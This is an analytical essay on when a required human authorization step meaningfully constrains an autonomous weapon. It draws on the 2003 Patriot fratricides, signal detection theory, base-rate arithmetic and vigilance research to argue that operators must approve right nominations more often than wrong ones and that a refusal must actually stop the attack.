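# When Does Required Human Authorization Actually Constrain an Autonomous Weapon?

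## What a human authorization step is and how to tell whether it constrains a weapon

Many modern weapons can find, classify and track a target automatically but cannot attack until a person approves. The authorization step is the point at which the weapon must wait for that approval. Air defense batteries and warships have one, and so do armies that use software to propose bombing targets. A target that the machine proposes is called a nomination. A nomination is wrong if nobody should attack it, such as a friendly aircraft, a civilian, or a false radar track.

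The US Army has used Patriot, an air and missile defense system, since 1984. In March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol on their radar screen marking an incoming object as a hostile missile heading toward them, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They queried the object by radio, got no reply, and had about a minute to approve or refuse a launch. The object they shot down was a British aircraft returning to base. The procedure included human approval, but whether that step constrained the weapon depends on whether such a crew would have treated a real missile and a friendly aircraft differently, or would have approved a launch against whatever the symbol marked.

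### The engagement sequence

An engagement has six steps: detect, classify, identify, decide, fire and, if necessary, abort. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) shows where people take part in Patriot's decision cycle. Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work on Army air defense as an engineering psychologist.

The machine does both detection and classification. In detection, the radar picks up an object and the computer opens a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. In classification, the computer compares the track with stored criteria and assigns it a type, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal).

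Identification means determining whose object it is, mainly with IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. IFF has five modes, some encrypted, which can work together or alone. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or a code the battery has not loaded.

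The crew may also have less independent evidence here than it appears from the screen. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles partly by the lack of an IFF reply. An operator who sees the hostile symbol and then takes the lack of a reply as confirmation has counted the same fact twice. Independent confirmation has to come from another source, such as flight schedules, safe corridors, another radar, or a call to headquarters. Hawley assigns this task to the humans in the cycle, who apply outside information and context to what the radar has found.

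Someone then judges whether the object is hostile, whether it is a valid target, and whether the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when a unit may shoot) permit an attack. Authority to engage can lie with a higher headquarters, which may see more of the airspace but less of the individual track. After launch, the missile steers itself toward the target. An operator can still abort it in flight, but that helps only if someone notices the mistake before the missile arrives.

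### Approval-required and veto-only control

Patriot's two operating modes differ at the decision step. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, which is approval-required control. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which is veto-only control.

Approval-required and veto-only control differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, loses the radio link or stays in doubt too long, a weapon under approval-required control doesn't fire, while one under veto-only control does. Veto-only control exists because a real missile can get through while an operator hesitates to approve a shot. Hawley describes ballistic missile engagements as too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly, and accepts a high level of automation against large salvos that would overwhelm a crew.

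The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes the same distinction in different terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input, but an operator can intervene to end the engagement. Lawyers and engineers often say a human is "in the loop" when the weapon needs approval and "on the loop" when the human can only veto. Because writers routinely confuse these terms, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten them in a pending update of the directive.

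A weapon can find, identify and prioritize targets automatically and still count as semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The definition depends on who controls that decision, so a weapon qualifies whether the operator studies each nominated target or approves it unread.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pressed this point on diplomats. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) ranks control on five levels, from a person who deliberates about a target before starting any attack down to a weapon that selects and attacks targets alone. Sharkey rejects both the third level, approval-required control, and the fourth, veto-only control. He argues that when a weapon requires approval, people come to accept the computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against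 it. He objects to the veto because a short time limit leaves no room for doubt, and because an attack that proceeds by default reverses the law's presumption in favor of civilians.

That second objection is serious, but it does not justify rejecting approval steps altogether. If people make more mistakes when they approve a machine's choice than when they choose for themselves, approval is the worse design, but they might still catch half of the machine's errors. How many they catch has to be measured for each combination of crew, display and available time.

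### Why people approve wrong nominations

How often a classifier's flags are correct depends on the base rate, which here is the share of tracks that are hostile. Suppose that one in every thousand tracks over a battlefield is hostile, and that a classifier flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and 1 percent of friendly ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 friendly ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. If half the tracks were hostile, 99 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. An operator who knows only that the classifier is "99 percent accurate" cannot tell which of these situations applies.

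A low base rate of wrong nominations also makes the operator's job a long watch for something that almost never happens. People get worse at detecting rare events as such a watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. A US general who wrote to Army researchers after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who reports the remark, considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to monitor an automated system closely for long.

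Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Even an attentive operator can show it by reading the output carefully, believing it and looking no further. The habit can seem reasonable, because following a machine that is nearly always right saves time and usually gives the correct answer. But it does harm in the few cases where the machine is wrong, which are the cases the authorization step exists to catch.

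Working with a machine that is usually right encourages a crew to approve its recommendations automatically. Frequent false alarms produce the opposite habit, alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. A weapon crew with alarm fatigue would delay or refuse authorization when a real missile comes. Crews can develop either habit without being told to.

### The two-part test

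An authorization step constrains a weapon only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The person approves right nominations more often than wrong ones.
2. A refusal stops the attack.

The first condition is discrimination, which compares the share of right nominations that the person approves (the right approval rate) with the share of wrong nominations that the person approves (the wrong approval rate). In the table, five imaginary operators receive the same 100 nominations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

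| What the operator does | Right nominations approved (of 90) | Wrong nominations approved (of 10) | Overall approval rate | Wrong targets among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 100% | 10% |
| Approves at random, half the time | 45 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 50% | 10% |
| Approves at random, nine times in ten | 81 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 90% | 10% |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 88 (98%) | 2 (20%) | 90% | 2% |
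| Checks, with no mistakes | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% | 0% |

The first three operators fail. The one who tosses a coin refuses 50 nominations and looks strict on paper, yet one approved target in ten is still wrong, the same proportion as in the machine's own list. Random refusal cuts the number of attacks and leaves their quality alone. The algebra is short. Let *p* be the share of nominations that are right, *H* the right approval rate and *F* the wrong approval rate. The share of wrong targets among those approved is

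(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *H* equals *F*, the two rates cancel and the result is 1 − *p*, the machine's own error share. The result changes only if *H* and *F* differ.

The last three operators all approve 90 percent of the nominations they see, although one is guessing, one is good and one is perfect. A high approval rate therefore proves nothing by itself, because most nominations may deserve approval. To show that an operator is rubber-stamping (approving wrong nominations about as often as right ones), critics also need to know how many nominations were wrong. Officials need the same information before citing a large number of refusals as proof of care.

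If a crew approves 500 nominations and all 500 are right, that record doesn't show what the crew would do with a wrong one. The wrong approval rate can be measured only on wrong nominations, which somebody has to identify afterwards or plant beforehand in an exercise.

Operators can discriminate well or poorly, and the first condition sets only a minimum. An operator who approves 98 percent of right nominations and 90 percent of wrong ones meets it but stops only one in ten errors. How far apart the two approval rates must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and refusing a right nomination can also lead to deaths. The test measures only what the person adds. A very accurate machine may rarely attack the wrong thing even when its operator approves everything, but that protection comes from the machine's accuracy, and the authorization step contributes nothing.

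The second condition, that a refusal stops the attack, sometimes fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that others in the workplace routinely disregard. With weapons, a veto can also arrive after the missile has launched, with no abort that works in the time remaining. One unit can refuse a target and a neighboring unit can fire at it. The machine can also resubmit the same nomination until somebody approves it. If each of five officers independently has a 30 percent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent.

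Research on human oversight of AI in general has reached a similar pair of requirements. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer needs causal power over the system and enough knowledge of the situation, as well as self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties the capacity to intervene to understanding when action is needed and having the means to carry it out. The two approval rates show whether meeting such requirements made any difference, since a crew can have the training, the display and the authority and still approve firing on a friendly aircraft as readily as on a missile. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. If an operator approves everything, approval-required control differs from veto-only control only by the time it takes to press the button.

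### Legal responsibility and moral respect

Governments also want a human decision partly so that someone is responsible, which has little to do with catching errors. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the view that keeping a human in the loop helps ensure that an actual person is accountable for what an AI system does. A signature can serve that purpose whether or not the signer can tell right targets from wrong ones. Investigators can identify an officer who approves everything, but that officer does not protect the people under attack. Gaube and colleagues warn about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. On Sterz and colleagues' account, moral responsibility requires knowledge and causal power, so such a person would not be fully responsible in the moral sense. A court or a board of inquiry may take a different view, but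 what the law demands of the human is a separate subject from what the human achieves.

The other reason is moral respect. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a decision to kill must come from someone who can understand what it means to take a life, and that a machine's decision wrongs the victim even when the target is lawful. An authorization step might satisfy them without separating right strikes from wrong ones. An officer can consider the moral weight of every strike and, working from the same faulty display, still approve the wrong ones as often as the right ones. Conversely, a clerk who checks each nomination against a list of friendly flight paths may stop most of the machine's mistakes without ever thinking about who is on board.

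## What detection theory predicts about a person approving a machine's targets

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to choose between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to measure how well receivers picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon extended it to people (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*). Researchers have since used it to study airport baggage screeners and doctors who read medical images. An authorization step poses the same kind of problem. A crew's approval rates for right and wrong nominations depend both on how well it can tell them apart and on how much evidence it demands before approving, and the theory measures these two factors separately.

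### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose a reviewer reduces everything known about a nominated object, such as its speed and flight path, to one number. The more the object looks like a proper target, the higher the number. Correct nominations score higher on average than incorrect ones, but scores vary because sensors are noisy and some friendly aircraft happen to fly like hostile ones. A chart of the scores shows two overlapping bell curves, one for incorrect nominations and, further to the right, one for correct nominations.

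Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores in each curve are. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can learn nothing from the score.

The criterion is the cutoff above which the reviewer approves. Approving a right nomination is a hit and approving a wrong one is a false alarm, so the hit rate is the right approval rate *H* and the false-alarm rate is the wrong approval rate *F*. With the cutoff halfway between the peaks, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 approves 84 percent of right nominations and 16 percent of wrong ones. With a d′ of 0.5, those rates are 60 and 40 percent. Some writers, including Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use the same arithmetic but treat the machine's error as the thing to detect,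 so that a hit is a caught mistake.

An observer can work backward from the two rates to the sensitivity:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The imaginary operator in the previous section who approved 88 of 90 right nominations and 2 of 10 wrong ones has a d′ of about 2.9. The three who approved everything or approved at random have a d′ of 0. The formula gives infinity for the operator who made no mistakes, but this is an artifact of the small sample, since ten wrong nominations are too few to establish perfection. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* describes a standard correction that adds half a case to each of the four counts, which lowers that operator's d′ to about 4.2.

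Moving the cutoff raises or lowers both rates together, so a reviewer who becomes more lenient approves more real missiles but also more friendly aircraft. Plotting *H* against *F* for every possible cutoff gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, which is different for each value of d′. An order to "be more careful" may only move a crew along its current curve. To approve more right nominations and fewer wrong ones, the crew needs a higher d′, which requires better evidence or better use of it.

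### Where the cutoff should be

How strict a reviewer should be depends on the loss from approving a wrong nomination and the loss from refusing a right one. Let *q* be the probability that a nomination is right, given everything the reviewer has seen. Approving it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) times the first loss, and refusing it has an expected loss of *q* times the second. Approval is the better choice when the odds that the nomination is right, *q*/(1 − *q*), exceed the first loss divided by the second.

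Those odds come from two places. The reviewer starts with the odds among nominations in general and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is from a right nomination than from a wrong one. On the chart it is the height of the right-hand curve divided by the height of the left-hand curve at the observed score. Rearranging gives the rule that Landy derives for an ideal observer. Approve when the likelihood ratio exceeds

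β = (wrong nominations ÷ right nominations) × (cost of approving a wrong one ÷ cost of refusing a right one)

Each cost is the difference between the outcome of the mistake and the outcome of the correct decision in the same situation. For bell curves of equal width, the matching cutoff, measured from the peak of the wrong nominations, is

*c* = d′/2 + ln β / d′

The first term is the halfway point. The second term raises the cutoff when wrong nominations are common or especially harmful, and lowers it when refusals are the greater danger.

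Landy points out that the two parts of β conflict for a baggage screener. Bombs are very rare, which favors a strict standard for calling a bag dangerous, but missing one is catastrophic, which favors a lenient standard. A missile crew watching the whole sky faces the same conflict. Much of it disappears once a good classifier has nominated a track, because most of the friendly aircraft have been ruled out. The odds and the costs may then both favor approval.

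### A person who reviews a machine's alarms

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model the person and the machine together. They consider automated factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person then looks at the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. The monitor and the person each receive information through a noisy channel, and the two channels share some of their noise.

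Sorkin and Woods found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the machine's alarm threshold interacts with the person's monitoring strategy. Designers usually set the threshold where the machine alone makes the best trade between missed events and false alarms. In the model, that setting is not the best for the pair. The threshold determines the mix of right and wrong alarms, and therefore how strict the person should be. It also determines how many alarms arrive, and therefore how much attention each can get. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by tuning the machine to the operator's workload.

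Adding a second reader therefore does not always help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) summarize the 1985 result as showing that the pair may outperform the person working alone only when the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Designers tend to raise that rate anyway because they assume that a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm. The problem is worse when hazards are rare.

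Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied detection theory to a weapon that finds and classifies targets but needs a person to authorize the attack. In their model, a rational operator uses a lenient cutoff for objects the machine calls targets and a strict one for objects it calls harmless. The better the machine, the further apart the two cutoffs should be. Some shift in the operator's cutoff is therefore correct, and detection theory can be used to calculate how large it should be. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI's recommendation changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, but that change alone does not prove bad judgment.

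### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The numbers in this example are illustrative except for the base rates, which come from a review of Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

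Suppose that the machine correctly nominates 99 percent of missiles and misclassifies one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over the campaign it produces on average

- 9 × 0.99 = 8.91 right nominations
- 41,000 × 0.0001 = 4.1 wrong nominations

Before the machine classifies a track, the odds are about 4,556 to 1 that it is friendly. A nomination shifts them to about 2.2 to 1 that it is a missile, before the reviewer has examined the track.

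A reviewer with independent evidence and a d′ of 2 then judges the nominations. If the two mistakes are equally bad, β is 4.1/8.91, or 0.46. Its natural logarithm is −0.776, so the best cutoff is 1 − 0.776/2 = 0.612. With that cutoff, the reviewer approves about 27 percent of the wrong nominations and 92 percent of the right ones. The table gives results for other weightings of the two mistakes and for weaker evidence, using the best cutoff in each case.

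| Reviewer's d′ | Cost of refusing a real missile, relative to approving a friendly | Friendly aircraft approved (of 4.1) | Real missiles refused (of 8.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, everything approved | Any | 4.1 (100%) | 0 |
| 2 | Equal | 1.1 (27.0%) | 0.74 (8.3%) |
| 2 | 10 times | 2.9 (70.5%) | 0.05 (0.6%) |
| 2 | 100 times | 3.9 (95.5%) | 0.001 (0.01%) |
| 0.5 | Equal | 3.7 (90.4%) | 0.32 (3.6%) |
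| 0.5 | 10 times | 4.1 (nearly 100%) | Nearly 0 |

The fractions are averages over many hypothetical campaigns of this size. In every row, the machine also fails to nominate an average of 0.09 missiles, and a person who reviews only its nominations cannot catch these.

The rows with a d′ of 2 all describe the same person looking at the same evidence. Yet the gap between the rates of correct and mistaken approval shrinks from 65 percentage points to 29 and then to less than 5 as refusing to fire on a real missile becomes more harmful. A narrow gap may therefore mean that the crew cannot tell missiles from aircraft, or that it can but considers a refusal too dangerous. Better displays address the first problem but may do little for the second.

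The machine's error rate matters just as much. If it misclassifies one sortie in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the campaign produces 41 wrong nominations. When both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who responds optimally now approves only 4 percent of the wrong nominations, but also refuses 41 percent of the real missiles. That reviewer looks much more vigilant than the one in the table, but has the same ability and a worse machine.

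### When near-automatic approval is the best response

The table shows that a diligent reviewer can produce a record of almost unbroken approval, which critics often read as evidence of laziness or blind trust. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the evidence must favor "friendly" by at least 2.2 to 1 to justify refusing. If refusing to engage a real missile is 10 times as bad as approving an attack on a friendly aircraft, the evidence must favor "friendly" by at least 22 to 1, and if it is 100 times as bad, by at least 217 to 1. Evidence that strong is uncommon, even when the aircraft is friendly.

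Forcing the crew to refuse more often could do harm. In the 10-to-1 case, moving a reviewer with a d′ of 2 to the halfway cutoff lowers approvals of friendly aircraft from 2.9 to 0.65 but raises refusals of real missiles from 0.05 to 1.4. The reviewer makes fewer mistakes in total, but when each refused missile counts as 10 approved friendly aircraft, the total loss rises from 3.4 to 14.8. Approving everything would give a loss of 4.1.

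Poor evidence leads to the same result without any difference in costs. The reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 approves 90 percent of the wrong nominations because the evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh the machine's verdict. Lynn and Barrett (2014) explain in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* that whenever base rates or costs favor one answer, weaker evidence should make a person lean further toward it. The reason is that the formula for the cutoff divides by d′. They compare the effect to crossing a cluttered room in the dark, where people walk more cautiously although there are no more obstacles and stepping on one hurts no more.

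People partly behave as detection theory predicts. Lynn and Barrett reanalyzed an experiment in which participants earned points for judging whether scowling faces were angry. In one group, missing an angry face carried a heavy penalty, and in another, angry faces were rare. In both groups, people with lower sensitivity leaned further toward the answer their conditions favored (correlations of magnitude 0.26 and 0.48, respectively), and those who came closer to the theoretical optimum earned more points. The correlations are modest, and many participants were far from the optimum.

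*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a similar result from models of AI advice. It compares people who receive an AI's advice with a scheme that combines independent judgments and has a second person break ties. When the AI was more accurate than the people, accepting its advice readily could beat the independent scheme, even for people who were bad at telling correct advice from incorrect, because they gained more from following the AI than they lost from its occasional errors. The pattern reversed when the people were more accurate than the AI.

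This does not make every lenient crew rational. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. By that definition, approving 95 percent of wrong nominations is correct at a cost ratio of 100 but badly over-reliant at a ratio of 1. A critic who calls the crew wrong therefore has to specify how bad each of the two mistakes is.

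That is a value judgment, and the people involved may disagree about it. A crew may fear a missile landing on its own position more than the loss of an aircraft it has never seen. A pilot's squadron would weigh the two differently. Gaube and colleagues note that the downsides an overseer sees in errors and in intervening affect how that person interprets warning signs. If a unit punishes hesitation and excuses mistaken launches, its crews have a reason to set a lenient cutoff, whatever their commanders say about caution.

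A crew can also err by using a cutoff set for a different base rate. The formula multiplies the odds by the cost ratio, so a hundredfold change in either has the same effect on the cutoff. In a heavy attack with 900 missiles instead of nine and the same 41,000 sorties, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and equal costs should approve about 95 percent of wrong nominations, as in the 100-times row of the table. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software. It considered this approach necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. In the model, a crew that kept the heavy-attack cutoff in the nine-missile campaign would approve 3.9 friendly aircraft as targets, compared with 1.1 for a crew that had adjusted.

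Even when near-automatic approval is the best choice, the authorization step achieves little. With equal costs, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 cuts the total loss from 4.1 to 1.8, but the reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 cuts it only to 4.0, however conscientiously that person works. At a cost ratio of 100, even the better reviewer saves the equivalent of less than a tenth of one friendly aircraft over the campaign.

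### How sensitivity grows with time

More time to look usually means better evidence, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that every second brings a new, independent sample of evidence of the same quality, and that the reviewer adds the samples up. After *t* seconds the distance between the average totals for right and wrong nominations has grown in proportion to *t*. The random scatter has grown only in proportion to the square root of *t*, because independent errors partly cancel. Since d′ is the distance divided by the scatter, it grows with the square root of time:

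d′ after *t* seconds = d′ after *T* seconds × √(*t*/*T*)

A reviewer who reaches a d′ of 2 after 60 seconds therefore has about 1.15 after 20 seconds and about 0.5 after 4. The next table applies this to the missile example, again with the best cutoff each time.

| Time to review | d′ | Wrong nominations approved, equal costs | Real missiles refused, equal costs | Wrong nominations approved, refusal 10 times as costly |
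|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2.00 | 27.0% | 8.3% | 70.5% |
| 20 seconds | 1.15 | 53.8% | 10.6% | 98.2% |
| 4 seconds | 0.52 | 89.3% | 3.9% | Nearly 100% |

If wrongly approving a friendly aircraft and wrongly refusing a missile are equally bad, cutting review time from a minute to 20 seconds doubles the share of friendly aircraft approved. If wrongly refusing a missile is 10 times as bad, a crew with 20 seconds stops fewer than one in fifty wrong nominations. As review time shrinks, the share of missiles refused first rises and then falls, because with very little time the best reviewer approves almost everything the machine nominates. Doubling d′, the measure of how well the crew can tell missiles from friendly aircraft, takes four times as long, so a few extra seconds help a crew that has four seconds far more than one that has a minute.

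The rule assumes that the person uses all the available time. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, found that the brain accumulates evidence only up to a bound, even when the environment sets the viewing time. A crew that reaches that bound after 10 seconds gains nothing from the next 50. Some people may not accumulate evidence at all. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* argues that researchers need to identify which strategy a subject is using before they draw conclusions about how the brain integrates evidence. If an operator decides after one glance, a longer window does not raise d′ above what that glance provides.

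Reading the display also takes time. If it takes three of the four seconds, one second remains for checking, and d′ drops to about 0.26. Evidence also doesn't always arrive steadily. Repeated queries to a dead transponder all go unanswered, so they add no new evidence. But Wickens and Colcombe note that predictions of a collision between aircraft become more reliable as the aircraft get closer, so the last seconds can be more informative than the first. The square-root rule is a reasonable starting point for a design calculation, but experiments are needed to show how time pressure affects real decisions.

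Douer and Meyer's model does not include time, so it gives the same results for approval-required and veto-only control, which differ only when the person does nothing.

### Evidence the machine has not already used

All the figures so far assume that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the machine's. If it is, the two combine like the sides of a right triangle. Douer and Meyer give the upper limit, which comes from work in the 1960s:

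combined d′ = √(human d′² + machine d′²)

The square-root rule for time is the same formula applied to many equal samples. The machine in the worked example has a d′ of about 6.0, so adding a reviewer with a d′ of 2 can raise their combined d′ to at most about 6.4.

A reviewer who sees only the machine's symbol cannot tell right nominations from wrong ones, regardless of training or courage, because every nomination carries the same symbol. The reviewer's two curves therefore coincide, and d′ among nominations is 0. The best policy is to approve everything or refuse everything, depending on how many nominations are wrong. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer should approve everything when 8.9 nominations are right and 4.1 are wrong. If 41 are wrong instead, the reviewer should refuse everything, which amounts to switching the weapon off.

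In most real cases, the reviewer's judgment is only partly independent of the machine's. The operator may look at the raw radar picture, for instance, but the computer used the same radar. Shared errors are especially damaging here because the reviewer sees only the cases that the machine has picked out. In the example, the machine nominates a friendly aircraft only when noise has pushed its evidence almost four standard deviations in the wrong direction. If the reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the machine's, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the friendly aircraft that reach the reviewer will look about one standard deviation more hostile than friendly aircraft usually do. The distance between the two peaks then shrinks from 2 to about 1. At a correlation of 0.5, it nearly disappears. Real noise seldom follows a bell curve so far from the center, so the exact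 numbers are unreliable. But a reviewer who does well on ordinary aircraft may do badly on the ones the machine misidentified.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested dependence directly. Participants watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The experimenters varied whether the person and the alarm worked from independent, partly independent or fully dependent information, and how readily each signaled a problem. The pair's sensitivity fell as their information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly with dependent information, which the experimenters thought was probably more common in real life.

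Douer and Meyer measure the operator's share of responsibility for the outcome by how much uncertainty remains about whether the weapon will fire once the machine's verdict is known. In their calculations, where targets made up a fifth of all objects, the operator's share fell below 20 percent when the machine's d′ was more than twice the person's, and came close to zero when it was more than three times as large. They conclude that people contribute significantly only when they have something the machine lacks, such as their own source of information.

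Douer and Meyer's measure has a weakness as a test of an authorization step, because it counts unpredictability as contribution. In the missile example, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 and equal costs scores about 9 percent, while a reviewer who decides each nomination by coin toss scores about 14 percent. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator, who would not decide by coin toss, but an investigator studying a real crew can't assume that and still needs the two approval rates.

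### Where the model's assumptions fail

The ideal reviewer sets the cutoff using the base rates, the machine's error rate and the costs, but real crews know none of these precisely. The figures of nine missiles and 41,000 sorties became available after the campaign, and a crew that sees a handful of nominations in a month can hardly estimate how many are wrong. The count of 4.1 wrong nominations also treats each sortie as a single opportunity for error. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 Patriot units deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide.

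According to Landy, people in experiments who know the odds and the payoffs typically move their cutoff in the right direction, but not as far as the theory recommends. In the missile example, this would make a crew stricter than the ideal reviewer. At a cost ratio of 10, it would approve between 16 and 70 percent of the wrong nominations and refuse more real missiles than it should. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from a similar observation, that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. Both findings conflict with the common picture of an operator who trusts the machine too much. They come mostly from laboratory tasks, however, and a military crew that has trained for years to trust its software may behave differently. Lynn and Barrett add that people adapt more easily to base rates than to payoffs, so a crew may respond to how often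 the machine is right but give too little weight to how serious each mistake would be.

The cutoff may also change over time. Landy cites studies in which it drifted during a single block of trials. If a crew's cutoff drifts, its average over a month can hide hours when the crew approved nearly everything.

Equal-width bell curves are a simplifying assumption. The scores of wrong nominations may spread more widely than those of real missiles, because wrong nominations are a mix of friendly jets, airliners and false radar tracks. Landy shows that when the widths differ, the best rule has two cutoffs. If the wrong nominations have the wider curve, the reviewer should approve only tracks that score between the cutoffs, and should distrust a track that scores much higher than real missiles usually do.

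The theory also assumes that each nomination is either right or wrong. Whether an object is a ballistic missile usually has a definite answer, but Parasuraman and colleagues argue that many real signals come in degrees and change with context. For example, US air traffic rules define a conflict between two aircraft by fixed distances, but controllers may act on a pair eight nautical miles apart in busy airspace and ignore a pair six miles apart in level cruise. The status of a person or a building in a war zone can be even less clear, and may change between the nomination and the strike. If two competent officers with complete information would disagree about a target, there is no single rate of wrong approvals to measure.

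The model also treats d′ as fixed, but it depends on how closely the reviewer looks, which can depend on what the machine has already concluded. At a cost ratio of 100, a reviewer who makes the best use of a d′ of 2 prevents only 0.2 mistaken approvals in the whole campaign, so automation bias makes almost no difference on most days. But a reviewer who has stopped looking still has a d′ of 0 on the day when the evidence against a nomination is overwhelming.

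## Laboratory experiments on vigilance, rare errors and false alarms

We can use detection theory to work out how best to use evidence, but we need experiments to learn how long people keep looking for it. Psychologists have studied three situations that bear on an authorization step: long watches in which little happens, searches for objects that are seldom there, and work with alarms that are often false. In the watch and search studies, participants report a rare event. For someone reviewing targets nominated by a machine that is usually right, the rare event is a wrong nomination. A "miss" in these experiments therefore corresponds to approving an attack on a wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft, and reluctance to report corresponds to readiness to approve.

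### Long watches

In 1943, the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Mackworth built the clock test, a simulated radar display on which a pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. Observers spent two hours watching for the double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more gradually after that.

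*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed Mackworth's first paper of 1948. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a commander who responds to a mistaken launch by telling crews to concentrate may not make them more vigilant.

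Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why vigilance fails. Observers may lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, or stop attending for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep.

Under approval-required control, an operator whose attention has lapsed can still authorize an attack by pressing "approve" out of habit.

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers' sensitivity fell. Mackworth and Taylor's tasks were faster, with a response every five seconds, compared with about one a minute or fewer in Broadbent and Gregory's. In the late 1970s, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. He tested this with sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute.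 Some listeners had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, and others had to notice that a tone was slightly louder than usual. Detections and false reports declined in every condition, but sensitivity, measured as d′, fell only for listeners who judged loudness at the fast pace.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of 138 conditions from 42 studies, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such declines are an artifact of very low false alarm counts.

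Suppose an observer's d′ stays at 3.5 during a watch, but the observer becomes stricter about reporting a target, so that detections fall from 84 to 69 percent. The expected number of false alarms among 100 harmless events falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the experimenter will probably record none in either period. The standard correction replaces each zero with half a case, which makes the false-alarm rate look the same in both periods. Measured d′ then drops from about 3.6 to 3.1, but this apparent loss of sensitivity is an artifact, because only the criterion changed.

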